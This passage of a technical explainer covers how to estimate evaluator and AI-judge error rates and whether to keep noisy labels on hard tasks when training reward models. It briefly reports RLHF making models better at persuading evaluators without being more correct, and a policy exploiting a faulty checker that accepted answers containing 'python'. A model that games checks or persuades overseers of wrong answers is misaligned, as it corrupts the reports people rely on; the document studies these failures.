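Length also has a large effect on accuracy. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested judges on pairs of records of agents' work. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked AI systems to find the step that caused a failure. The accuracy of existing methods fell from 35–50% on short records to below 15% on long ones, although part of that drop is expected because long records have more steps to choose from. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), very long records reduced judges' ability to locate the first error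 more than their ability to classify individual steps.

These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of length. In OSReward, failed attempts were markedly longer than successful ones, so comparing short and long records also partly compares successes with failures.

Errors can also become more convincing as AI systems improve. In 2024 Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could make a model better at persuading people that its answers were correct without making it better at the task. Their evaluators judged answers to reading and programming questions under time limits. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* later found a related pattern among AI judges, which accepted failures more often when the agent was more capable. One judge based on GPT-4o accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed attempts, depending on the agent. Because the agents differed in ability, this comparison doesn't show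 that RLHF caused the difference. But an error rate measured on one agent's work may be wrong for another's.

Human experts also make mistakes on hard cases. Wan and colleagues built a test set from attempts that their system could not confidently label as successes or failures. A human expert accepted 84% of the successful attempts, but 20% of the attempts the expert accepted had failed. An AI judge based on GPT-5.5 was stricter. It accepted 70% of the successful attempts, and 13% of the attempts it accepted had failed.

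People don't always agree with their own earlier judgements either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 cases (59%) where they had called it only slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is small enough for chance to explain it.

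Overall, these people preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. Suppose each person has a stable preference and each verdict independently matches it with probability $r$. Ignoring ties, a person's two verdicts will agree with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$, so 68% agreement implies that $r$ is 80%. This calculation gives an error rate without an answer key, but it overstates reliability if people repeat their own mistakes.

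### Estimating error rates from repeated labels

In 1979 Dawid and Skene introduced a model that estimates each evaluator's reliability from the verdicts of different evaluators, and it is still a standard method for combining labels. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes the model and several ways to fit it.

The model treats the ideal label $y$ as unknown. For a comparison between responses $a$ and $b$, it gives each evaluator one probability of choosing $a$ when $a$ is better and another of choosing $b$ when $b$ is better. It also estimates how often $a$ is better. Its key assumption is conditional independence. For three verdicts $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, this means:

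$$P(v_1, v_2, v_3 \mid y) = P(v_1 \mid y)\,P(v_2 \mid y)\,P(v_3 \mid y)$$

In other words, if we already knew the ideal label, learning one evaluator's verdict would not help us predict another's.

A simplified version shows how the method works. Suppose that evaluator $j$ is right with the same probability $p_j$ whichever response is better. Two evaluators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so evaluators 1 and 2 agree with probability

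$$P(\text{agree}) = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If we define $s_j = 2p_j - 1$, so that $s_j$ is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect reliability, this becomes

$$2P(\text{agree}) - 1 = s_1s_2$$

Now suppose that three evaluators label the same 1,000 comparisons, with these results:

| Verdicts | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 510 |
| Evaluator 1 disagrees with the other two | 110 |
| Evaluator 2 disagrees with the other two | 150 |
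| Evaluator 3 disagrees with the other two | 230 |

Evaluators 1 and 2 agree on 510 + 230 = 740 comparisons, so $s_1s_2 = 2 \times 0.74 - 1 = 0.48$. In the same way, $s_1s_3 = 0.32$ and $s_2s_3 = 0.24$. These three equations have three unknowns. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives

$$s_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

Therefore $s_1 = 0.8$, and evaluator 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for evaluator 2 and 70% for evaluator 3.

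Two evaluators would not be enough, because agreement on 740 comparisons could mean that they are right 90% and 80% of the time, or 100% and 74%. With three evaluators, the full model has seven unknowns: two probabilities for each evaluator, plus the share of comparisons in which $a$ is better. Three evaluators can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose shares must add up to 100%, so there are seven independent numbers. These are just enough to estimate the unknowns if every evaluator's verdicts carry some information about the ideal label. With two evaluators, there would be five unknowns and only three independent numbers.

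Even with three evaluators, there is a second solution. Reliabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same table as 90%, 80% and 70%, because reversing every ideal label swaps right and wrong verdicts. Analysts usually choose between the solutions by assuming that evaluators do better than chance. This is reasonable for most tasks, but it leads to the wrong solution for any group of comparisons that evaluators get wrong more often than not.

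With more evaluators, or when some verdicts are missing, Dawid and Skene's method uses an iterative procedure called expectation maximization. It can start from majority votes:

1. Take the majority verdict as the first guess at each ideal label.
2. Estimate each evaluator's reliability from how often they match these guesses. In the example, this gives 89%, 85% and 77%.
3. Use these reliabilities to calculate the probability that each response is the better one.
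4. Estimate the reliabilities again, weighting by these probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In the example, the estimates settle at 90%, 80% and 70%. The procedure can settle on a poor solution if the initial guesses are bad.

A developer who has the reliabilities can combine verdicts better than a majority vote does. Suppose evaluator 1 prefers $a$, the other two prefer $b$, and both responses were equally likely to be better before the verdicts. Evaluator 1's verdict multiplies the odds for $a$ by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The other two verdicts multiply the odds for $b$ by (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3) ≈ 9.3. The probability that $b$ is better is only 51%. A majority vote would also choose $b$, but it would not show how uncertain that choice is.

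### Adding difficulty to the model

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that an evaluator is equally reliable on every case with the same ideal label. A 2009 model called GLAD, short for "generative model of labels, abilities, and difficulties", allows reliability to vary from case to case:

$$P(\text{evaluator } j \text{ is right on case } i) = \sigma(\alpha_j\beta_i)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the evaluator's ability, $\beta_i$ is a positive number that is larger for easier cases, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model. An evaluator with an ability of 2.2 is right 90% of the time when $\beta_i = 1$ and 63% when $\beta_i = 0.25$. As cases become harder, $\beta_i$ approaches zero and the evaluator's reliability approaches 50%.

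In GLAD, an evaluator with positive ability never does worse than chance, so the model can describe hard cases that force competent evaluators to guess, but not hard cases that mislead them. In one version of the model in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024), the probability of being right is $\sigma(\alpha_j - \beta_i)$, where a larger $\beta_i$ now means a harder case. Reliability therefore falls below 50% when difficulty exceeds ability.

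Several models were tested on five dentists' judgements of tooth decay in about 4,000 X-rays. The Dawid–Skene model predicted too many X-rays with divided votes, while models that accounted for difficulty matched the real pattern more closely. If one dentist misses some decay, it is probably hard to see, so the others are more likely to miss it too. Their errors are then related even if they never discuss the X-ray, which violates the Dawid–Skene model's assumption of conditional independence.

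Even with the better fit, the model can't identify unanimous mistakes. If all five dentists report no decay, the tooth may be healthy and easy to judge, or it may have decay that is very hard to see. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the model has to rely on its prior assumptions about difficulty to choose between these explanations. If extreme difficulty is rare under those assumptions, the model will infer that the tooth is healthy.

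### When evaluators share a mistake

Suppose three evaluators label 800 easy comparisons and 200 hard ones. On the easy comparisons, each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. On the hard ones, all three use the same shortcut, such as trusting a confident citation. They always give the same verdict, which is right only 40% of the time. A developer who applies the simplified method to the agreement rates will get these results:

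| Comparisons | Actual reliability | Agreement between any two | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 200 hard | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| All 1,000 | 80% | 85.6% | 92% |

The method gives the right answer for easy comparisons. For hard ones, it treats perfect agreement as perfect accuracy, and analyzing the comparisons separately by difficulty makes the estimate worse.

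This could reverse the decision about reward model A. Suppose the developer asks these evaluators to label the 2,000 unsupported cases, and A disagrees with their verdicts on 10% of them. If the developer trusts the verdicts, A's overall error seems to be 6.4% + 0.2 × 10% = 8.4%, which is below the 15% limit. But if the evaluators are wrong on 60% of the unsupported cases, A must be wrong on between 50% and 70% of them. Its overall error is then between 16.4% and 20.4%, so it should fail.

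AI judges share mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote among the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, even though at least one judge in their pool was right on 99% of attempts.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that between 19% and 37% of majority votes were wrong on five benchmarks. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, the majority of 17 judges was wrong on 23% of items. If 17 judges made independent errors and each was right 70% of the time, their majority would be wrong on only 4% of items. The judges on MMLU must therefore have been considerably less accurate than that, shared many errors, or both.

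Ba and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene model to find the half of the MMLU items on which the panel's verdict seemed most certain, but 9.3% of those verdicts were still wrong. Their own method also measures whether judges' verdicts change when the answers appear in a different order or the grading instructions change. It reduced the error in the most trusted half to 6.2%. Such tests can expose verdicts that depend on irrelevant details, but a wrong verdict that stays the same through every change will still look reliable.

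### What can expose a shared mistake

Labelling more comparisons of the same kind would not help, since the three evaluators would still agree on every hard one. But *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can sometimes draw useful conclusions without knowing the judges' error rates. If a judge gives only pass or fail, does better than chance, and makes errors at the same rates for every AI system, the pass rates it gives are enough to rank the systems correctly. With three or more score levels, the same assumptions do not guarantee a correct ranking. Equal error rates are a demanding condition even for pass or fail, since judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* accepted more failures from stronger agents.

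Extra evaluators can help if only some of them share the mistake. Three evaluators provide just enough information to estimate the unknowns, but none to check the model. In the simplified version, four evaluators provide six pairwise agreement rates for only four unknowns. If two of the four are similar AI models that share errors, they will agree more often than the other rates imply, and the developer can detect this.

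A mistake shared by all four is much harder to detect. If a fourth evaluator behaves like the other three in the example above, all four will agree on 72.5% of comparisons. A model with independent errors and the same pairwise agreement predicts 72.2%. With a large enough sample, the developer could detect this and other small differences, but would learn only that the model is wrong, not which unanimous verdicts were mistaken or whether any of them were.

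Trustworthy labels provide stronger evidence. Suppose experts check a sample of an AI judge's verdicts on proofs. Let $s$ be the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts, $f$ the share of incorrect proofs that it accepts, and $q$ the share of all proofs that it accepts. Choi and colleagues use a standard formula to recover the share that are actually correct:

$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If the judge accepts 80% of all proofs, 95% of correct ones and 50% of incorrect ones, then $\theta$, the fraction of proofs that are correct, is 0.30/0.45, or 67%. If $f$, the acceptance rate for incorrect proofs, is actually 70%, then $\theta$ is only 40%. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to errors in $f$ when the judge accepts correct and incorrect proofs at similar rates.

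This correction often saves little human work. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of AI models, with one model judging the other's answers to text questions. For only 6 pairs, measuring the judge's error rates required fewer human labels than directly checking a random sample of answers, even under favourable assumptions. It did so for none of the pairs on the benchmark with images. The checked cases must also be representative, so error rates from short proofs can't safely correct verdicts on long ones. If nobody can supply trustworthy labels for the long proofs, the developer has to obtain another kind of evidence or use bounds that hold however the evaluators' errors are related.

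Planted errors are one such kind of evidence, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into records of correct work by a simulated customer-support agent. One AI judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault left both unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the records with these faults, and it flagged the original correct records at exactly the same rate.

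Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting a judge's flag rate on the original records from its flag rate on the faulty versions. The difference was zero for those four kinds of fault. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct records.

A developer could test evaluators of long proofs in the same way, by removing a necessary step from a proof that Lean has verified and asking them to judge both versions. If most evaluators accept the damaged proof, their agreement on other proofs of that kind is weak evidence. Passing the test would be less informative, because whoever removed the step already knew what kind of error to look for, and the errors AI systems make on their own may be harder to find.

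## Keeping, down-weighting or dropping labels on hard tasks

If evaluators miss many of the errors planted in long proofs, a developer can nonetheless train the reward model on their labels for such proofs, give those labels less weight, or drop them and train only on easier comparisons. A developer who drops them is hoping for easy-to-hard generalisation, meaning that a model trained on easy cases also gets better at hard ones.

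Researchers have published evidence for keeping, down-weighting and dropping labels on hard tasks. Some found that hard examples were the most useful, while others found that models did better without them. Much of this apparent conflict disappears once we account for whom the examples were hard for and what kind of mistakes the labels contained.

### What each option assumes

Keeping every label works if evaluators are right more often than not in every group of comparisons that the reward model can distinguish, because wrong labels then shrink the reward gaps without reversing them. To test this, the developer can ask experts to label some of the hardest comparisons they can still judge. If the reward model matches the ordinary evaluators' labels more often than the experts' labels, it has probably learned the evaluators' mistakes.

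Weighting labels by reliability requires an estimate of how often they are wrong. Suppose evaluators make mistakes at a rate $e$, whichever response is better. On a close comparison, each of their labels then carries $(1-2e)^2$ times as much information about the reward gap as a correct label:

| Reliability | Information per label | Labels needed to match one correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 1.6 |
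| 80% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 70% | 16% | 6.3 |
| 60% | 4% | 25 |

A developer who drops 1,000 labels with a reliability of 60% therefore loses only about as much information as 40 correct labels would provide.

A lower weight does not correct the bias in these labels. In the earlier example with 30% wrong labels, a reward model that can recognise the hard comparisons will still learn a gap of 0.66 instead of 2.20, given enough training, whatever weight those labels all share. To correct the gap itself, the developer can build the error rate into the Bradley–Terry model:

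$$P(\text{label favours } a) = (1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $e = 0.3$ and labels that favour $a$ 66% of the time, this gives the right gap of 2.20. If the developer underestimates $e$ as 0.2, the gap is only 1.19. If the developer overestimates it as 0.35, the formula can't produce a probability above 65%, so training will push the gap up without limit. Reward gaps that keep growing on hard comparisons are a sign that the assumed error rate is too high.

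The weights can also be learned during training. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used small models to label data for a larger one. When the data differed from what the small model had trained on, the larger model was often less accurate than the small one, including for 11 of 19 kinds of image distortion. Their method, RAVEN, uses several small models and learns a weight for each while it trains the larger one. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate small model, although it had no correct labels to check them against.

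RAVEN learns one weight per labeller, so it can't represent an evaluator who is reliable on code but not on proofs. It also begins with the examples on which all the labellers agree, so if they share a mistake, the larger model will learn that mistake first.

### Early evidence for easy data

Dropping hard labels looked promising in 2024. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions covered science, general knowledge and arithmetic. The team defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps, and measured success with this ratio:

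$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

If a model's accuracy on hard questions is 50% with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, then training on easy questions achieves 80% of the improvement that training on hard ones does. For Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, this figure was usually between 70% and 100%.

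These results used correct labels. Hase and colleagues then made labels on hard questions wrong twice as often as labels on easy ones, using high-school science questions as the easy set and college questions as the hard set. Once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong, the model did better on hard questions if it had trained on easy questions rather than hard ones. Training on easy questions was also better more often than not when hard labels were correct but cost twice as much.

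The 10% threshold doesn't transfer directly to preference labels. These questions had four possible answers, so if 60% of labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, the correct answer would still be the most common label. In a comparison between two responses, labels become useless at an error rate of 50%.

Hase and colleagues suggest that training on easy questions draws out knowledge the model already has. If so, such training can help a reward model judge a long proof only when the underlying language model already knows enough to judge it. The benefit also shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, while training on third-grade ones recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort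 can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

Later experiments on preference data also favoured easy examples. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) trained language models directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and got better results after removing the difficult ones. Removing them mattered more than ordering the examples by difficulty, and the benefit was larger on a dataset known to contain wrong labels. However, the paper defined difficult examples as those with a high validation loss, which wrong labels also produce, so some of them were probably just mislabelled.

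Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* by assuming access to a perfectly accurate reward model. They called a pair easy if this model gave its two responses very different scores. Training on easy pairs was consistently better, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. But the two responses in a hard pair were almost equally good, so mislabeling the pair would do little harm. A valid proof and one with a subtle but fatal gap would count as an easy pair, although evaluators may find them very hard to tell apart.

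Developers can also keep the hard pairs but introduce them late in training. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, trained reward models on AI-labelled pairs, then used each reward model to train a policy. With a small language model, the resulting policies beat the original model on summaries in the following shares of comparisons, according to GPT-4o:

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Win rate |
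|---|---|
| Easy pairs only | 77% |
| Ordinary pairs, which are often hard | 80% |
| Ordinary pairs, sorted from easy to hard | 86% |
| Easy, intermediate and then ordinary pairs | 88% |

GPT-4o may share some of the AI labeller's preferences, so these figures could overstate the improvement. They still suggest that hard pairs with imperfect labels can be worth keeping.

### Hard for people or hard for models

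A model may struggle with questions that people find easy. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. It treats each model as a student taking an exam, and calculates the chance of a correct answer with the ability-minus-difficulty formula described earlier for evaluators.

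They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bins by difficulty, trained a model on one bin and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training mostly helped on bins close in difficulty to the training bin. The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew, and when the gap was large, the trained model sometimes did worse than before training. This happened whether the training bin was easier or harder than the test bin. On one set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins reduced accuracy on easy questions.

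Their difficulty scores did not closely match human ones. Difficulty for models correlated with the number of reasoning steps at 0.49 on grade-school arithmetic, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems (the scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no correlation). The strongest correlation with any human measure on any benchmark was 0.56.

This helps explain the conflict with Hase and colleagues. A set of questions that are easy for people will include many that are hard for models, so training on it covers the whole range of difficulty for models. It can't be the full explanation, because one of the seven measures that Hase and colleagues used was also based on models and gave similar results. Two other differences probably matter. Hase and colleagues divided questions into two or three broad groups, which hides what happens at the extremes. They also compared training on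 easy questions with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training.

Hard tasks look much more valuable in reinforcement learning when a program can check the answers. *Chart-RL* (2026) trained models to answer questions about charts. Training on easy tasks lowered scores on two benchmarks by about 1%, while training on hard tasks raised them by 17% and 12%. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared five levels of difficulty and found that models trained on the harder levels could also solve easy problems, but those trained on easy levels did not improve on hard ones. The hard tasks in both papers had reliable rewards, so dropping them would have removed useful data.

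All of these experiments used the difficulty of answering questions, but a reward model judges answers, and judging may generalise better from easy tasks to hard ones. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhiqing Sun and others, in which language models trained on easy tasks did not necessarily improve on harder ones but reward models could.

Unsupported cases may differ from supported ones in kind as well as difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that nearly every training method improved results on longer versions of the same problems, such as plans with five steps instead of three. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the gains were close to zero or negative. A developer who trains on code with tests and hopes to judge research reports is relying on this second, weaker kind of generalisation.

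### Misleading features and unanswerable questions

If the correct response in easy comparisons is usually also the more confident one, a reward model can do well on them by learning to reward either correctness or confidence. The developer can tell which it learned only from comparisons where the more confident response is wrong, and these may be the hard ones they dropped.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models distinguish true statements from false ones without labels on this hard task. Some methods used labels from a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. Others used no labels.

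One hard task was to choose the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The authors attribute the difference to models detecting agreement more readily than punctuation or tense, which makes the methods more likely to learn agreement instead of the truth.

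The failure was more complete on political statements. The prompt was about whether a statement was factually correct, but the answers from all but one family of methods matched its political leaning better than its accuracy.

The team then mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value statements that have no correct answer. An ideal method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics, so nearly all the variation in its scores would come from the mathematics. A method that was equally confident about both would get about half its variation from the mathematics. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but the mathematics contributed less than 60% of the variation for every method that had no labels from the mixed task.

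These results suggest that a reward model can give as large a reward gap when a comparison has no correct answer as when it has one. A developer therefore couldn't rely on a small gap to flag the comparisons that the model can't judge. The test was somewhat artificial, since few real datasets mix arithmetic with political opinions, and the models did not write out their reasoning before answering. Combining the methods helped with some misleading features but did not reliably solve the problem.

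### Errors that follow a pattern

Many methods for cleaning up labels assume uniform noise, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied errors that depend on what the evaluator is comparing. In a simplified form of their notation, the error rate for a pair of behaviours $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ is

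$$N(\tau_1, \tau_2) = P\big(\text{observed label} \neq \text{ideal label} \mid \phi(\tau_1), \phi(\tau_2)\big)$$

where $\phi$ picks out features of each behaviour. Under uniform noise, $N$ is the same for every pair. Under feature-dependent noise, it might be higher for two behaviours that look alike, or for two that differ only in a detail that is easy to miss.

Li and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk and run, using labels that they had corrupted in different ways. They tested RIME, a method that treats a label as suspect if it differs sharply from the reward model's prediction. RIME can detect random errors because the reward model can learn the right pattern from the correct majority of labels, and the wrong labels then differ from its predictions. But if evaluators keep making the same mistake on the same kind of comparison, the reward model can learn to predict the wrong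 label, and RIME then doesn't treat that label as suspect.

RIME can also miss errors on pairs that the reward model scores almost equally, because neither label differs much from the model's prediction. The table shows the average total reward that the robots earned after training with random errors and with errors on these close pairs.

| Labels flipped | Running robot, random errors | Running robot, close pairs | Walking robot, random errors | Walking robot, close pairs |
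|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 550 | 848 | 918 |
| 20% | 555 | 455 | 633 | 674 |
| 30% | 473 | 182 | 363 | 498 |
| 40% | 309 | 2 | 120 | 113 |

Errors on close pairs badly damaged the running robot but mostly did less harm than random errors to the walking one. Across three robots and eight kinds of patterned error, patterned errors at a 10% rate did more damage than random errors at the same rate in 20 of 24 cases (83%). Many of these differences were small compared with the variation between the five runs in each setting, so the 83% probably overstates how clear the pattern is. RIME's filter often failed to help. On the running robot, at least one method with no filter beat RIME in 94% of settings.

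Errors that follow a pattern can also be harmless. In a task that required balancing a pole, a small AI evaluator chose the wrong image 46% of the time. The resulting policy scored −201, while a policy trained with the same share of random errors scored −2,237 (scores closer to zero are better). Most of the evaluator's mistakes involved nearly identical images, so choosing the wrong one made little difference.

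Long proofs can be a much worse case, because two proofs may look almost identical even though one is valid and the other contains a fatal gap. Labeling errors on such pairs are both predictable and serious.

### Why some training tolerates wrong labels

Results from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards seem much more encouraging. In this training, a program typically checks each of the policy's answers against a reference answer or a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in these checks. In one study, a model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 5% to 72% even though the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 76%.

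*Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains this tolerance with a single number:

$$J = \text{share of correct answers accepted} - \text{share of incorrect answers accepted}$$

If $J$ is positive, random errors mainly slow learning down. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, the policy comes to produce mostly wrong answers. When the check accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones at the same rate $e$, $J$ equals $1-2e$. Wrong preference labels at rate $e$ multiply the distance between a preference probability and one half by the same factor.

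This explanation works only for errors unrelated to an answer's content. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than how common they are.

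Some of the apparent tolerance to wrong labels arose because some of those labels were correct. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had treated as containing only wrong answers, and found that at least 16% of the answers were correct. After they removed these, training on wrong answers gave accuracy 8–10% lower than training on correct ones. Training on wrong answers was also no better than rewarding the policy just for putting its answer in the required format, so any remaining improvement probably had little to do with the content of the labels.

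The wrong answers in that dataset came from the model itself, so it already tended to give them. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also replaced correct answers with the model's own most common mistakes, but found that models tolerated more wrong labels. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did nearly as well as with clean data. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels, while Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong.

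These findings can be reconciled because Rahman and colleagues mainly asked whether training still helped, while Zhu and Kang measured how much wrong labels reduced accuracy. The loss ranged from 1.5% with 10% wrong labels to 9.8% when all were wrong. A model can improve when trained on wrong labels and still be much less accurate than one trained on correct labels. Rahman and colleagues also removed every problem that the model never solved in 16 attempts, so they did not test tolerance of wrong labels on the hardest tasks.

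Llama's rewards during training were almost the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising wrong answers as easily as right ones. Developers can check for a similar warning sign when training a reward model. If the model fits the hard labels quickly but does not improve on separate hard comparisons with trustworthy labels, it is probably learning the evaluators' errors.

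When Zhu and Kang made half of the labels wrong, a method that corrects for the average error rate did not consistently beat ordinary training, even when given the true rate. The errors depended on the question, so no single rate described them. Human mistakes caused similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples of questions translated into database queries and found errors in 62%. Models trained on the corrected versions were 6–12% more accurate.

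*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) gives another reason why standard corrections don't suit verifiable rewards well. Many of them estimate how often one label is mistaken for another, but a mathematics problem has unlimited possible wrong answers. Reward models avoid this problem because preference labels have only two values. They still need an error rate for each kind of comparison, and the methods that estimate one from repeated labels fail when evaluators make the same mistake.

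### Choosing for a particular dataset

| What made the hard cases hard | Labels on the hard cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People find them hard to answer | Correct | Easy data are nearly as good (Hase and colleagues) |
| People find them hard to answer | Wrong twice as often as easy labels | Easy data are better once 10% of easy labels are wrong (Hase and colleagues) |
| Models find them hard to answer | Correct | Easy data give little help on the hardest cases (Kordi and colleagues) |
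| The responses are almost equally good | Based on an accurate reward model | Easy data are better (Wibisono and colleagues) |
| The reward model is unsure which is better | Wrong on those pairs in particular | A noise filter often fails (Li and colleagues) |

The developer should keep labels on hard tasks if they are trustworthy, as they are for computer-checked proofs. If evaluators are close to guessing and their errors look random, the labels contain so little information that dropping them loses almost nothing. If evaluators consistently accept the same convincing mistakes, the labels make the learned reward function worse, and neither lowering their weight nor correcting for the average error rate will fix this. The developer should then drop them or pay for better ones.

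None of the rows covers the unsupported cases in the running example, where one response may be much better than the other, people struggle to see which, and their errors may follow a pattern. Researchers can't easily run an experiment on real cases of this kind, because they would need the ideal labels to score it.

### What generalisation can show about unsupported cases

The developer can at least study how error changes with difficulty among the supported cases. Suppose they sort the 8,000 supported comparisons into four equal groups, from easiest to hardest to judge, and find these error rates:

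| | Easiest | Second | Third | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 4% | 6% | 9% | 13% | 8% |
| Reward model B | 9% | 10% | 12% | 13% | 11% |

Model A is better overall, but its advantage disappears in the hardest group. Its error rises by 2, 3 and then 4 percentage points as the groups get harder. If the next rise is 5 points, its error on the unsupported cases will be 18%, and its overall error will be 6.4% + 0.2 × 18% = 10%, below the 15% limit.

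That estimate assumes that the unsupported cases are the next step on the same scale of difficulty. They may instead contain a misleading feature that was rare or harmless in all four groups, in which case the error could jump. Even with many more than four points on the curve, we couldn't rule this out.

As a stronger test, the developer can train a new reward model without any of the labels for one kind of supported case, such as computer-checked proofs, and then measure its error against those labels. If the error is high, the developer has good reason not to rely on generalisation to research reports. A low error is weaker evidence in favour, because somebody or something could judge the hidden cases, and whatever prevents this for the unsupported cases may also make the reward model get them wrong.

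## Correcting for selection with Heckman's model

Economists have long dealt with a similar missing-data problem in studies of wages. They can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and people who could earn very little are more likely to stay out of work, so the average recorded wage overstates what people could earn on average. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed that this bias works like a variable missing from a regression, so an analyst who can estimate that variable can add it to the regression.

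### Two equations with linked errors

The method is easiest to understand with grades instead of comparisons. Suppose an AI system answers many hard questions and evaluators grade only some of the answers. The model has a selection equation, which determines whether answer $i$ gets a grade, and an outcome equation, which determines the grade $y_i$ that it deserves:

$$\text{answer } i \text{ gets a grade if } w_i\gamma + u_i > 0$$

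$$y_i = x_i\beta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $w_i$ holds the recorded features that affect whether evaluators grade the answer, $x_i$ holds those that affect the grade, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are their weights. The error terms $u_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ stand for everything unrecorded. Heckman's standard version assumes they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, where $u_i$ has standard deviation 1 and $\varepsilon_i$ has standard deviation $\sigma$.

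If $\rho$ is zero, grades are missing at random. It could be positive if evaluators prefer to grade clearly written answers and clear writers also make fewer mistakes. Among graded answers, the average grade is then too high:

$$E[y_i \mid \text{graded}] = x_i\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(w_i\gamma), \qquad \lambda(c) = \frac{\phi(c)}{\Phi(c)}$$

$\Phi(c)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $c$, which here equals the share of such answers that evaluators grade. $\phi(c)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $c$. The ratio $\lambda = \phi(c)/\Phi(c)$, called the inverse Mills ratio, is large when evaluators grade few answers of a kind and close to zero when they grade nearly all of them.

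Suppose evaluators grade 30% of hard answers, the correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation is 2, and the true average grade is 6. The standard normal curve has 30% of its area below −0.524, where its height is 0.348, so $\lambda$ is 0.348/0.30 = 1.16. The graded answers will average 6 + 0.5 × 2 × 1.16 = 7.16, and the ungraded ones would average 5.50.

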